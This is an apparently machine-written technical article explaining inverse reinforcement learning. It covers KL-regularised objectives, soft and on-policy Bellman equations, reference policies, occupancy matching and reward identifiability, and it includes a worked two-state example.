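# Recovering rewards from demonstrations with KL-regularised objectives and Bellman-consistency constraints

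## Rewards, Q-functions and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises total reward over time. In IRL, the algorithm is given behaviour, usually from a person who is good at the task, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

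Sometimes the reward is interesting in itself, as when a health economist wants to know how doctors trade risk against benefit. It also transfers to new environments better than the behaviour does. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) points out that copying an expert's actions directly (behavioural cloning) gives little guidance once the environment changes, whereas a reward can be used to compute a new plan. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

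Stuart Russell posed the problem as inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it. They characterised the whole set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, found that set to be large, and proposed heuristics for choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964, and economists have long estimated very similar models, which they call dynamic discrete choice models.

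Many recent methods recover the reward through a Q-function, which scores an action by everything that follows from it. They fit the Q-function to the demonstrated actions and relate it to a reward through the Bellman equation. They also use a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the solution close to a prior or a reference.

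### The decision process

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

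Discounting scales down later rewards. A reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. The state value is the expected discounted total from a state onward when the agent follows policy π:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-function is the same total with the first action chosen by hand. It is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

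Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state. This is the Bellman equation. It splits the long-run value of an action into what the action pays now and what the next state is worth. For tasks that end, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use the common device of an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which every reward is zero, so that nothing after the end adds to the total.

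People do not always take the best action, and a model that gave mistakes zero probability would break at the first one. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann policy, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)), with the sum over all actions b.

Here γ is the discount factor and β is the rationality coefficient, although economists, including Rawat and Rust, often write β for the discount factor. At β = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. As β grows, the probability of choosing the action with the highest Q-value approaches 1.

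The formula leaves open which Q-function goes into it, and authors differ. Everything turns on how the demonstrator will act from the next state onward, in other words on the V(s′) in the Bellman equation. Three versions are in use:

- On-policy: V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), an average over what the demonstrator actually does. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define their demonstrator's Q-values this way.
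- Optimal: V(s) = max Q(s,a), as if every later choice were perfect. Ramachandran and Amir use this one, so their demonstrator may slip now but values each action as though no slip would ever follow.
- Soft: V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s,a)), a smoothed maximum that exceeds the true maximum by at most (1/β) ln of the number of actions.

Kang (2026) derives the soft version in two ways in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. In the first, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which rewards it for keeping its choices random. In the second, which comes from economics, the agent always picks the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that it sees and the observer does not. When the scales of the entropy bonus and the shocks match, both derivations give the same Q-function and the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which one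 applies.

The soft version also connects the Boltzmann policy to a second founding paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. In a deterministic environment, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The paper illustrates the difference with three equally rewarding routes from A to B. One splits off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and then divide. Under the action-level model with optimal Q-values, the lone route gets probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, purely because of where the roads fork. Under the path model, each gets 1/3. Soft Q-values (with β = 1 and no discounting) make the action-level model agree with the path model, because the shared stretch is then worth ln 2 more than the lone route and is chosen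 with probability 2/3.

In practice, the difference between the path model and the action-level model can be modest. Ziebart and colleagues trained both on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested them on 7,403 held-out trips. The path model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model.

### The inverse problem and its cost

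A demonstration is a list of triples (s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action the demonstrator took, and s′ is the next state. According to Kang, the problem is inverse because the list contains no rewards.

We can use the Boltzmann policy to test a candidate reward. We compute the Q-function that the reward implies, use it to find the probability of each recorded action, and multiply these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of the demonstrations, leaving out the transition probabilities, which are the same for every candidate reward and so do not affect comparisons. Ramachandran and Amir started Bayesian IRL by combining this likelihood with a prior distribution over rewards and using Bayes' theorem to obtain a posterior, which gives the plausibility of each reward after seeing the data.

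The obvious algorithm is to propose a reward, compute its Q-function, score the demonstrations, adjust the reward, and repeat. Computing the Q-function is the difficult step. The Bellman equation has Q on both sides, since the value of the next state is computed from Q-values, so finding Q from r means solving for a fixed point. This is a complete planning problem, and the algorithm has to solve a new one for each candidate reward.

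Rawat and Rust give the operation counts. Successive approximation, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, needs on the order of |A||S|² operations per sweep, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The error shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and nearly 690 at γ = 0.99. Policy iteration, the main alternative, converges in a few rounds, but each round solves a linear system, which takes on the order of |S|³ operations.

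These counts assume that one can list the states. When the states are images or medical records, planning means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar observe that a single run easily takes hours and that a sampling method would repeat it thousands of times. A thousand three-hour runs add up to 125 days. Chan and van der Schaar name this inner-loop planning as the most important of the obstacles that had confined Bayesian IRL to small problems.

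Ramachandran and Amir recognised this difficulty and reduced it with PolicyWalk, a sampler that moves through the space of rewards in small steps and keeps track of the current optimal policy. While that policy stays the same, Q is a linear function of the reward and takes little computation to update. When the policy changes, a few rounds of policy iteration from the old one are usually enough to find the new one. The computation still depends on problem size, however, and the loop remains despite many attempts to shorten it. Chen and colleagues still describe it as a major bottleneck in 2026.

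The reverse calculation has no loop. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

If Q is known, the only unknowns on the right-hand side are the transition probabilities. Given those, one subtraction per state and action yields the implied reward. There is no fixed-point equation to solve, because r appears only once. For a finite problem, the computation is a single matrix product, R = (I − γP)Q, where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the expectation has to be estimated from recorded next states, which reduces accuracy but still requires no planning.

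In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) compared PolicyWalk with a sampler that proposes Q-values and derives the rewards from them. They used small grid mazes with known dynamics. On 9 states, each effectively independent sample took 0.86 seconds with PolicyWalk and 0.20 with the new sampler. On 144 states, it took 246.43 and 0.77 seconds. Part of that gap arises because the new sampler also uses gradients to choose its proposals. A version of PolicyWalk with the same gradient-based sampling took 18.44 seconds on the larger maze, so gradient-based sampling accounts for a factor of about 13, and working from Q-values to rewards for a further factor of about 24.

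### A two-state example

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows what demonstrations do and do not settle. It has two states and two actions, L and R. In state 1, L ends the episode and R leads to state 2. In state 2 both actions end the episode. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, the rationality coefficient is β = 1, and every episode starts in state 1. The demonstrator behaves as follows:

| State | Action | What follows | Probability of the action |
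|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | Episode ends | 0.2 |
| 1 | R | State 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | L | Episode ends | 0.1 |
| 2 | R | Episode ends | 0.9 |

Suppose that the log is long enough to pin these probabilities down exactly. To get from them to Q-values, divide the Boltzmann probabilities of the two actions in a state. The denominators are the same and cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

β[Q(s,R) − Q(s,L)] = ln[π(R|s) / π(L|s)].

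With β = 1 this gives

Q(1,R) − Q(1,L) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386,

Q(2,R) − Q(2,L) = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.197.

The behaviour determines only those two numbers, which give two equations for four Q-values. The pair Q(2,L) = 0 and Q(2,R) = 2.197 predicts the same choices in state 2 as the pair 50 and 52.197. More data from the same demonstrator would not help, because the probabilities are already exact. Rawat and Rust state the general result that choice probabilities identify differences in Q within a state but never the levels. Identifying the differences also requires knowing β. If the demonstrator's coefficient had been 2, the same behaviour would have implied gaps half as large, 0.693 and 1.099.

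The levels matter as soon as one computes a reward. Set Q(1,L) and Q(2,L) to zero, purely for illustration, and use the optimal form of the Bellman equation. Three of the four actions end the episode, so their rewards equal their Q-values: 0 for L in either state and 2.197 for R in state 2. The fourth action, R in state 1, leads to a state worth 2.197, and its implied reward is

r(1,R) = 1.386 − 0.9 × 2.197 = −0.591.

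The demonstrator picks this action four times in five, yet its immediate reward is negative, because the action is worth taking only for the rewards that follow it. Adding the same constant to every Q-value in state 2 would change r(1,R) but not the behaviour, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one value of r(1,R) over another.

(The example flatters the forward calculation. No state ever recurs, so one can plan by working backwards from state 2 to state 1. The expensive iterations come in when the agent can return to where it has been.)

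### Three terms in one objective

A method that works through Q-values therefore has to fit the actions, settle what the actions leave open, and make sure that the numbers it calls Q-values really are long-run totals of some reward. A common template gives each job its own term:

maximise (log-likelihood of the actions) − (KL term) − λ × (Bellman inconsistency).

The first term is higher when the Q-values make the recorded actions more probable. In 100 episodes of the example whose frequencies match the probabilities exactly, R is chosen 80 times and L 20 times in state 1, then R 72 times and L 8 times in state 2. Q-values with the correct gaps give a log-likelihood of −76.0, while Q-values that are equal within each state, equivalent to tossing a coin, give −124.8. As Chan and van der Schaar note, using this term alone is behavioural cloning. It does not use the recorded next states or constrain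 the overall level of the Q-values in each state.

The KL term keeps the solution close to a chosen distribution, which helps select among solutions that explain the demonstrated actions equally well. The distributions it compares vary by method. The Bellman term ties the Q-function to the reward, so that an action's Q-value is consistent with its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. The consistency weight λ controls how heavily the objective penalises mismatches between the Q-function and the reward.

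Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), uses all three terms because it trains a reward distribution and a Q-function side by side and must keep them consistent. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a distribution over Q-values and compute the reward distribution from it. Their loss has only the action term and the KL term, with no λ, because they use the Bellman equation to calculate the reward.

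## What the KL term compares

Papers on learning from demonstrations describe many different objectives as KL-regularised. They all use the same KL formula but apply it to different distributions, and one of these choices changes what the recovered reward means.

For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)].

It is an average of log-ratios in which P supplies the weights. It equals zero when P and Q are identical and is positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes the weights and therefore the result. In state 2 of the example, the demonstrator chooses L with probability 0.1 and R with probability 0.9. Compared with a coin toss,

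KL(demonstrator‖coin) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.368,

KL(coin‖demonstrator) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511.

The gap grows as L becomes rarer. If the demonstrator chose L once in a thousand times, the values would be 0.685 and 2.761. If the demonstrator never chose it, they would be 0.693 and infinity. In general, KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever Q rules out something that P does, but it increases only modestly when P leaves out something that Q does. When P is the data and Q is the fitted model, KL(P‖Q) is called the forward KL, and the model has to cover everything in the data. The reverse KL swaps these roles, so the model can fit one part of the data and leave out the rest.

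Four pairings are common:

| KL term | First distribution | Second distribution | Changes the Bellman equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Demonstrator's actions | Learner's policy | No |
| Reference policy | Policy of the agent who is deciding | Reference policy | Yes |
| Occupancy | States and actions the learner visits | States and actions the demonstrator visits | No |
| Reward prior | Approximate posterior over rewards | Prior over rewards | No |

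### The likelihood as a KL divergence

The log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions is a KL divergence in disguise. Suppose the log contains N state-action pairs. Let d(s) be the share of them in state s, and let π_D(a|s) be the share of visits to s in which the demonstrator took action a. Grouping identical pairs turns the average log-likelihood into

(1/N) Σ ln π(a|s) = Σ d(s) Σ π_D(a|s) ln π(a|s).

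Replacing ln π with ln π_D − ln(π_D/π) splits the right-hand side in two:

−Σ d(s) H(π_D(·|s)) − Σ d(s) KL(π_D(·|s)‖π(·|s)).

Here H is the entropy, −Σ π_D ln π_D, which depends only on the data. The policy with the highest likelihood is therefore the one with the smallest forward KL from the demonstrator. In the 100 episodes of the example, the demonstrator makes 100 visits to state 1 and 80 to state 2. A coin-tossing policy has a KL of 0.193 in state 1 and 0.368 in state 2. Weighted by visits, these sum to 100 × 0.193 + 80 × 0.368 = 48.7, which is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, −76.0 and −124.8, apart from rounding.

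*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the log-likelihood and this KL as alternative losses for IRL. The two are the same loss up to a constant when every recorded visit counts equally. If an objective already contains the log-likelihood, adding a forward KL from the demonstrator only raises the weight on the demonstrations.

The KL term penalises a policy for giving low probability to the actions the demonstrator took in the states they visited. It does not change the Bellman equation. If its weight is zero, the objective does not depend on the demonstrations. As its weight grows, the result approaches behavioural cloning, and the other terms only determine which Q-function is selected from those that fit the actions equally well.

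The direction of the KL matters when the policy class is too narrow to match the demonstrator. Suppose half the drivers steer around an obstacle at −1 and half at +1, and the learner must use a single bell curve. Minimising the forward KL matches the curve's mean and variance to the data, so the most probable action is to drive straight at the obstacle. Minimising the reverse KL would place the curve mostly on one side. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) reports that behavioural cloning often interpolates in this way and that an approximate reverse-KL method imitated such demonstrations more reliably. The problem is less pressing for a Boltzmann policy over a handful of actions, because unrestricted Q-values can reproduce any set of positive probabilities exactly.

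### A reference policy inside the decision problem

In KL-regularised control, the divergence belongs to the model of how the demonstrator decides. The demonstrator has a reference policy π_ref, such as a habit or a default, and pays a price for departing from it. The objective is to maximise

E Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − τ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π_ref(·|sₜ)) ],

where the temperature τ sets the price.

To find the best policy, take the Q-values as given and look at one state. The agent there maximises

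Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)).

Define a candidate solution by reweighting the reference:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π_ref(b|s) exp(Q(s,b)/τ).

Taking logs and rearranging gives Q(s,a) = τ ln[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + τ ln Z(s). If we substitute this for Q in the agent's objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

τ ln Z(s) − τ KL(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s)).

The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*. So π* is optimal, and the value of the state is

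V(s) = τ ln Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

This V(s) goes into the Bellman equation, so the reference policy affects the value of every later state as well as the current choice.

A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy is equivalent to an entropy bonus, up to a constant. With |A| actions, KL(π‖uniform) = ln|A| − H(π), so subtracting the penalty from the reward adds τH(π) − τ ln|A| at each step. The resulting policy is the Boltzmann policy with β = 1/τ. In a task that never ends, the constant is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is optimal. It matters if the agent's actions determine when an episode ends, because an entropy bonus rewards the agent for continuing and a KL penalty never does.

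The temperature τ connects the three versions of the Bellman equation. As τ approaches zero, V(s) approaches the maximum Q-value among the actions with nonzero probability under π_ref, which gives the optimal version. As τ goes to infinity, the policy approaches π_ref and V(s) approaches the average of Q under π_ref, which gives the on-policy version for π_ref.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, invert these equations to get the reward:

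r(s,a) = τ ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

An action is evidence of reward to the extent that the demonstrator takes it more often than the reference policy would. Watson and colleagues drop the two value terms and use the log-ratio alone as a reward for improving a cloned policy. This reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero in unfamiliar states. It is zero there only if the clone falls back to the reference policy when it has no data. Ordinary neural-network policies do not, so the method needs a modified architecture. Further training must also use a lower temperature, because the clone is already optimal at the original one.

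*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the matching result for an entropy bonus, that the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is a valid reward. An agent that maximises this reward plus the bonus minimises the discounted sum of KL(π‖π_D) over the states it visits, and so copies the demonstrator.

A good fit to the behaviour cannot show which reference policy is right. For the entropy case, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) states that any policy with positive probabilities, paired with any state-value function, is optimal for exactly one reward. The same algebra works with any reference policy that gives every action positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that the reward is still well defined if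 the demonstrator did not choose actions this way, but it may not be the demonstrator's actual reward.

### The example with other reference policies

In the two-state example, set τ = 1 and let L earn zero in both states. The demonstrator's behaviour stays fixed: R with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2. Dividing the probabilities of the two actions now gives

Q(s,R) − Q(s,L) = ln[π(R|s)/π(L|s)] − ln[π_ref(R|s)/π_ref(L|s)].

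With a uniform reference, the last term is zero and the gaps are 1.386 and 2.197, as before. The value of state 2 is ln(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9) = 1.609, so r(1,R) = 1.386 − 0.9 × 1.609 = −0.062.

Now suppose the reference chooses R nine times in ten in both states. In state 2, the demonstrator chooses R as often as the reference, so the gap is ln 9 − ln 9 = 0. In state 1, the demonstrator chooses R less often than the reference, so the gap is ln 4 − ln 9 = −0.811. State 2 is then worth ln(0.1 + 0.9) = 0, and r(1,R) = −0.811.

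| Assumption about the demonstrator | Q(1,R) − Q(1,L) | r(1,R) | r(2,R) | Best plan with no penalty or bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 1.386 | −0.686 | 2.197 | R, then R |
| Uniform reference | 1.386 | −0.062 | 2.197 | R, then R |
| Reference picks R with probability 0.9 | −0.811 | −0.811 | 0 | L |
| Reference equals the demonstrator's policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | All plans tie |

All four rows predict the same choice probabilities, but a planner using the reward from the second row would go to state 2, while one using the reward from the third would end the episode at once. Choosing different levels for the Q-values could not reconcile the two rewards, because both actions in state 2 end the episode. The difference between their rewards therefore equals the gap in Q, which is 2.197 in one case and 0 in the other.

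The effect also appears in larger problems. Chen and colleagues ran their method on three simulated walking and swimming tasks, first with a uniform reference and then with a frozen Gaussian policy not fitted to the demonstrations. The uniform reference gave higher returns on Swimmer (285 against 208) and Walker2d (4,933 against 4,722), but the Gaussian did better on Hopper (3,868 against 3,414). They conclude that demonstrations cannot separate an unknown reference from the reward without further assumptions. Choosing a reference means making an assumption about the demonstrator's psychology that more of the same data does not test.

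### Matching where the learner goes

Behavioural cloning compares actions only in states that the demonstrator reached, so a learner that drifts elsewhere has nothing to copy. Occupancy matching addresses this by comparing where the two policies spend their time. The occupancy measure of a policy is

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that it spends taking action a in state s. The reverse KL between the learner's occupancy and the demonstrator's, KL(d^π‖d^D), splits into two parts. One is the KL between their distributions over states. The other is KL(π‖π_D), averaged over the states that the learner visits. The term therefore penalises going where the demonstrator does not go, as well as acting differently on arrival.

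Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, show that minimising this KL is a reinforcement learning problem with reward ln(d^D/d^π). *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is difficult because d^D is unknown. GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, by Ho and Ermon) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal ln(d^D/d^π). GAIL itself minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but symmetric. The classifier needs new samples of the learner's behaviour at every update.

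ValueDICE, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids the fresh behaviour. It starts from an identity that expresses the KL through an arbitrary function x(s,a):

−KL(d^π‖d^D) = min over x of { ln E_D[exp(x)] − E_π[x] }.

It then sets x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)], where a′ is drawn from the learner's policy. When x is averaged over the learner's occupancy, the terms from successive time steps cancel, leaving only (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]. Recorded demonstrations and starting states are then enough to compute the objective.

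The substitution has the form of the Bellman equation solved for the reward, with ln(d^π/d^D) in place of the reward and ν in place of the Q-function. This log-ratio is zero everywhere once the learner matches the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator wanted. Kang makes the same point about GAIL, whose classifier outputs one half everywhere at a perfect match. Kang also shows that occupancy matching constrains at most a weighted average of Bellman errors, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. Occupancy matching neither changes nor enforces the Bellman equation. GAIL combines its divergence with an entropy bonus, so with no weight on the divergence the learner acts as randomly as it can, and with unlimited weight it matches the demonstrator's occupancy as closely as its policy class allows.

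Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, tested whether occupancy methods outperform cloning because of the direction of the KL or because they match states. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, an occupancy method using the reverse KL scored 8,043, and one using the forward KL scored 7,924. Cloning also uses the forward KL, so direction cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because cloning's score on the Walker task fell from 1,804 with four demonstrations to 726 with 32, which suggests a weak baseline. Kang cites later work by Li and colleagues (2022) that attributes the gains of methods like ValueDICE over a strong cloning baseline entirely to differences in architecture and regularisation. Ghasemipour and colleagues also did not test whether reverse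 KL helps when demonstrators disagree.

Relative-entropy IRL sounds like another method of this type, but its KL does not involve the demonstrator. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a distribution P over whole paths that stays close to the paths of a baseline policy. The demonstrator enters through constraints: P must match the demonstrator's average feature counts (discounted totals of chosen quantities, such as time spent off the track) to within a tolerance. The solution is

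P(path) ∝ P_base(path) exp(θ·f(path)),

where f contains the path's feature counts and θ the reward weights. This is the reference-policy formula applied to whole paths, and no Bellman equation appears in it. With very loose tolerances, P equals the baseline and θ is zero. With zero tolerance, the feature counts must match exactly. If the baseline distribution over paths is uniform, minimising the KL is the same as maximising entropy, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes.

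The method's practical benefit is that it needs sampled paths but no transition model. On a 50 × 50 grid, Boularias and colleagues recovered a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten additional random paths. A maximum-entropy method that first had to learn the transitions did not recover the large reward at the goal.

### The prior over rewards

In Bayesian IRL, the KL compares beliefs about the reward. With prior p(R) and likelihood p(D|R) for the demonstrations D, the posterior is

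p(R|D) = p(D|R) p(R) / p(D).

The denominator p(D) sums or integrates over every possible reward, which is rarely feasible. Variational inference therefore picks a manageable family of distributions q(R), such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Writing out the KL and substituting Bayes' rule gives

KL(q‖p(R|D)) = E_q[ln q(R) − ln p(D|R) − ln p(R) + ln p(D)]

= ln p(D) − { E_q[ln p(D|R)] − KL(q‖p(R)) }.

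The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln p(D), the log of the evidence. Since ln p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the distance to the posterior by the same amount. AVRIL's objective is based on this bound.

Suppose there are two candidate rewards, A and B, each with prior probability one half. The demonstrator picks R in state 2 with probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B. If we observe a single choice of R, then p(D) = 0.7, ln p(D) = −0.357, and the posterior probability of A is 0.643. Keeping q at the prior gives an ELBO of −0.399. Putting all of q on A improves the fit but adds a KL penalty of ln 2, so the ELBO is −0.799. Setting q to the posterior gives −0.357, the highest possible value.

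The term KL(q‖p(R)) penalises a belief q for moving away from the prior p(R). Its weight is 1 under Bayes' rule but can be changed. With weight w, the best unrestricted q is proportional to p(R) p(D|R)^(1/w). As w approaches zero, q concentrates on the rewards with the highest likelihood and no longer represents uncertainty about the others. As w goes to infinity, q returns to the prior and the demonstrations have no effect. Changing w does not affect the Bellman equation, which is part of p(D|R) and can be used there in any of its versions.

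The formula for q has the same form as π_ref exp(Q/τ), and Watson and colleagues call the solutions of such problems pseudo-posteriors. A prior over rewards and a reference policy respond differently to data, though this resemblance makes them easy to confuse. Each new demonstration adds to ln p(D|R) while the prior stays the same, so the prior loses influence wherever behaviour is informative. It keeps its influence over quantities that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as the overall level of the Q-values in each state. The reference policy's influence does not shrink as data accumulate. In the example, it moves the gap in state 1 from 1.386 to −0.811 whether there are a hundred episodes or a million.

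## What Bellman consistency determines about the reward

The Bellman equation converts a Q-function into a reward without any planning, but it does not determine which Q-function to use. Demonstrations narrow the choice to a family of Q-functions, each with its own reward. These rewards all predict the same behaviour in the environment where the demonstrator acted, but they can predict different behaviour if that environment changes.

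### Three equations for the reward

All three versions of the Bellman equation give r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], but each defines V(s′) differently. V(s′) is the demonstrator's average Q-value at s′ in the on-policy version, the highest Q-value in the optimal version, and the log-sum-exp, (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s′,b)), in the soft version.

In the two-state example, set Q(1,L) and Q(2,L) to zero again. The three versions agree about the actions that end the episode, since nothing follows them. They disagree about R in state 1, because they put different values on state 2:

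| Version | Value of state 2 | r(1,R) |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.98 | −0.39 |
| Optimal | 2.20 | −0.59 |
| Soft | ln(1 + 9) = 2.30 | −0.69 |

For a given Q-function, the on-policy reward is never lower than the optimal reward, which is never lower than the soft reward. This is because an average of Q-values cannot exceed their maximum, and their log-sum-exp cannot fall below it.

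The distance between the on-policy and soft answers has a simple form. Taking logs of the Boltzmann policy and rearranging gives, for every action b,

V_soft(s) = Q(s,b) − (1/β) ln π(b|s).

Averaging the right-hand side over the demonstrator's choices gives

V_soft(s) = Σ π(b|s) Q(s,b) + (1/β) H(π(·|s)),

where H is the entropy. The soft value is the on-policy value plus an entropy term, so the two rewards differ by γ/β times the expected entropy of the next choice. In state 2 the entropy is 0.325, and 0.9 × 0.325 = 0.293, which is the gap between −0.393 and −0.686.

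The two equations give different rewards for the same choice. Under the soft equation, the demonstrator goes to state 2 partly for the entropy bonus available there, so a lower immediate reward is enough to explain the choice. The on-policy equation has no entropy bonus, so the reward alone has to explain it. It is therefore a mistake to compute a reward with one equation and plan with the other. An agent that receives an entropy bonus and the on-policy reward of −0.39 would choose R in state 1 with probability 0.84, compared with 0.8 for the demonstrator.

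### One free number per state

If the transitions are known, every Q-function implies exactly one reward, even a Q-function that predicts the demonstrator's behaviour badly. Bellman consistency therefore doesn't rule out any Q-function when the reward can be any function of state and action. Only the demonstrator's behaviour can rule one out, and it determines only the differences between Q-values in the same state.

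Conversely, each reward has exactly one soft Q-function. Kang proves this by showing that applying the soft Bellman equation to any two Q-functions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times its previous value. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the corresponding fact for the on-policy equation with a fixed policy in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Choosing a reward is therefore equivalent to choosing a Q-function.

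Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, or two in the example.

To see what changing these numbers does, add an amount Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s. The average, the maximum and the log-sum-exp all rise by Φ(s), so under any of the three equations the new reward is

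r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

This is potential shaping, with Φ as the potential. The agent gains Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) at the first step, then γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) at the second, and so on, so all the added terms except Φ(s₀) cancel along any path. Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore gains the same amount, which leaves the ranking of plans and the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 to help reinforcement learners without changing what they learn. The converse matters more for IRL. Two rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy under the same transitions and discount factor must differ by potential shaping. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Cao and colleagues gave the version for entropy-regularised IRL.

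Demonstrators who never err leave an even larger family of possible rewards. Their choices reveal which action is best but not by how much, so the data constrain the reward through inequalities instead of the equations that a Boltzmann demonstrator provides. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that giving every action the same reward is then always a valid answer, since it makes all behaviour optimal. They shrink the set of possible rewards by adding imperfect demonstrators and specifying an upper limit on how far each one falls short of optimal behaviour.

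### The log-policy as a reward

One member of the family requires no calculation beyond estimating the policy. Take β = 1 and set

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s).

If every state has value zero, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) = ln π(a|s), and the soft value is ln Σ π(a|s) = ln 1 = 0, as assumed. The Boltzmann policy for these Q-values is exp(ln π(a|s)) = π(a|s), which is the demonstrator's policy. In the example, r(1,R) = ln 0.8 = −0.22 and r(2,R) = ln 0.9 = −0.11, while r(1,L) = −1.61 and r(2,L) = −2.30.

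This reward satisfies the soft Bellman equation and maximises the likelihood. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore describes behavioural cloning as a solution to maximum-likelihood IRL when nothing else restricts the reward. A method can score perfectly on both the action term and the Bellman term without learning anything beyond the policy.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-policy, used as a reward, still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transitions and discount factor stay the same. If the true rewards in the example are those with L at zero, going right twice is worth −0.686 + 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.291 more than ending the episode with L. With the log-policy as the reward, going right twice earns −0.223 − 0.9 × 0.105 = −0.318 and ending at once earns −1.609, so the difference is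 again 1.291.

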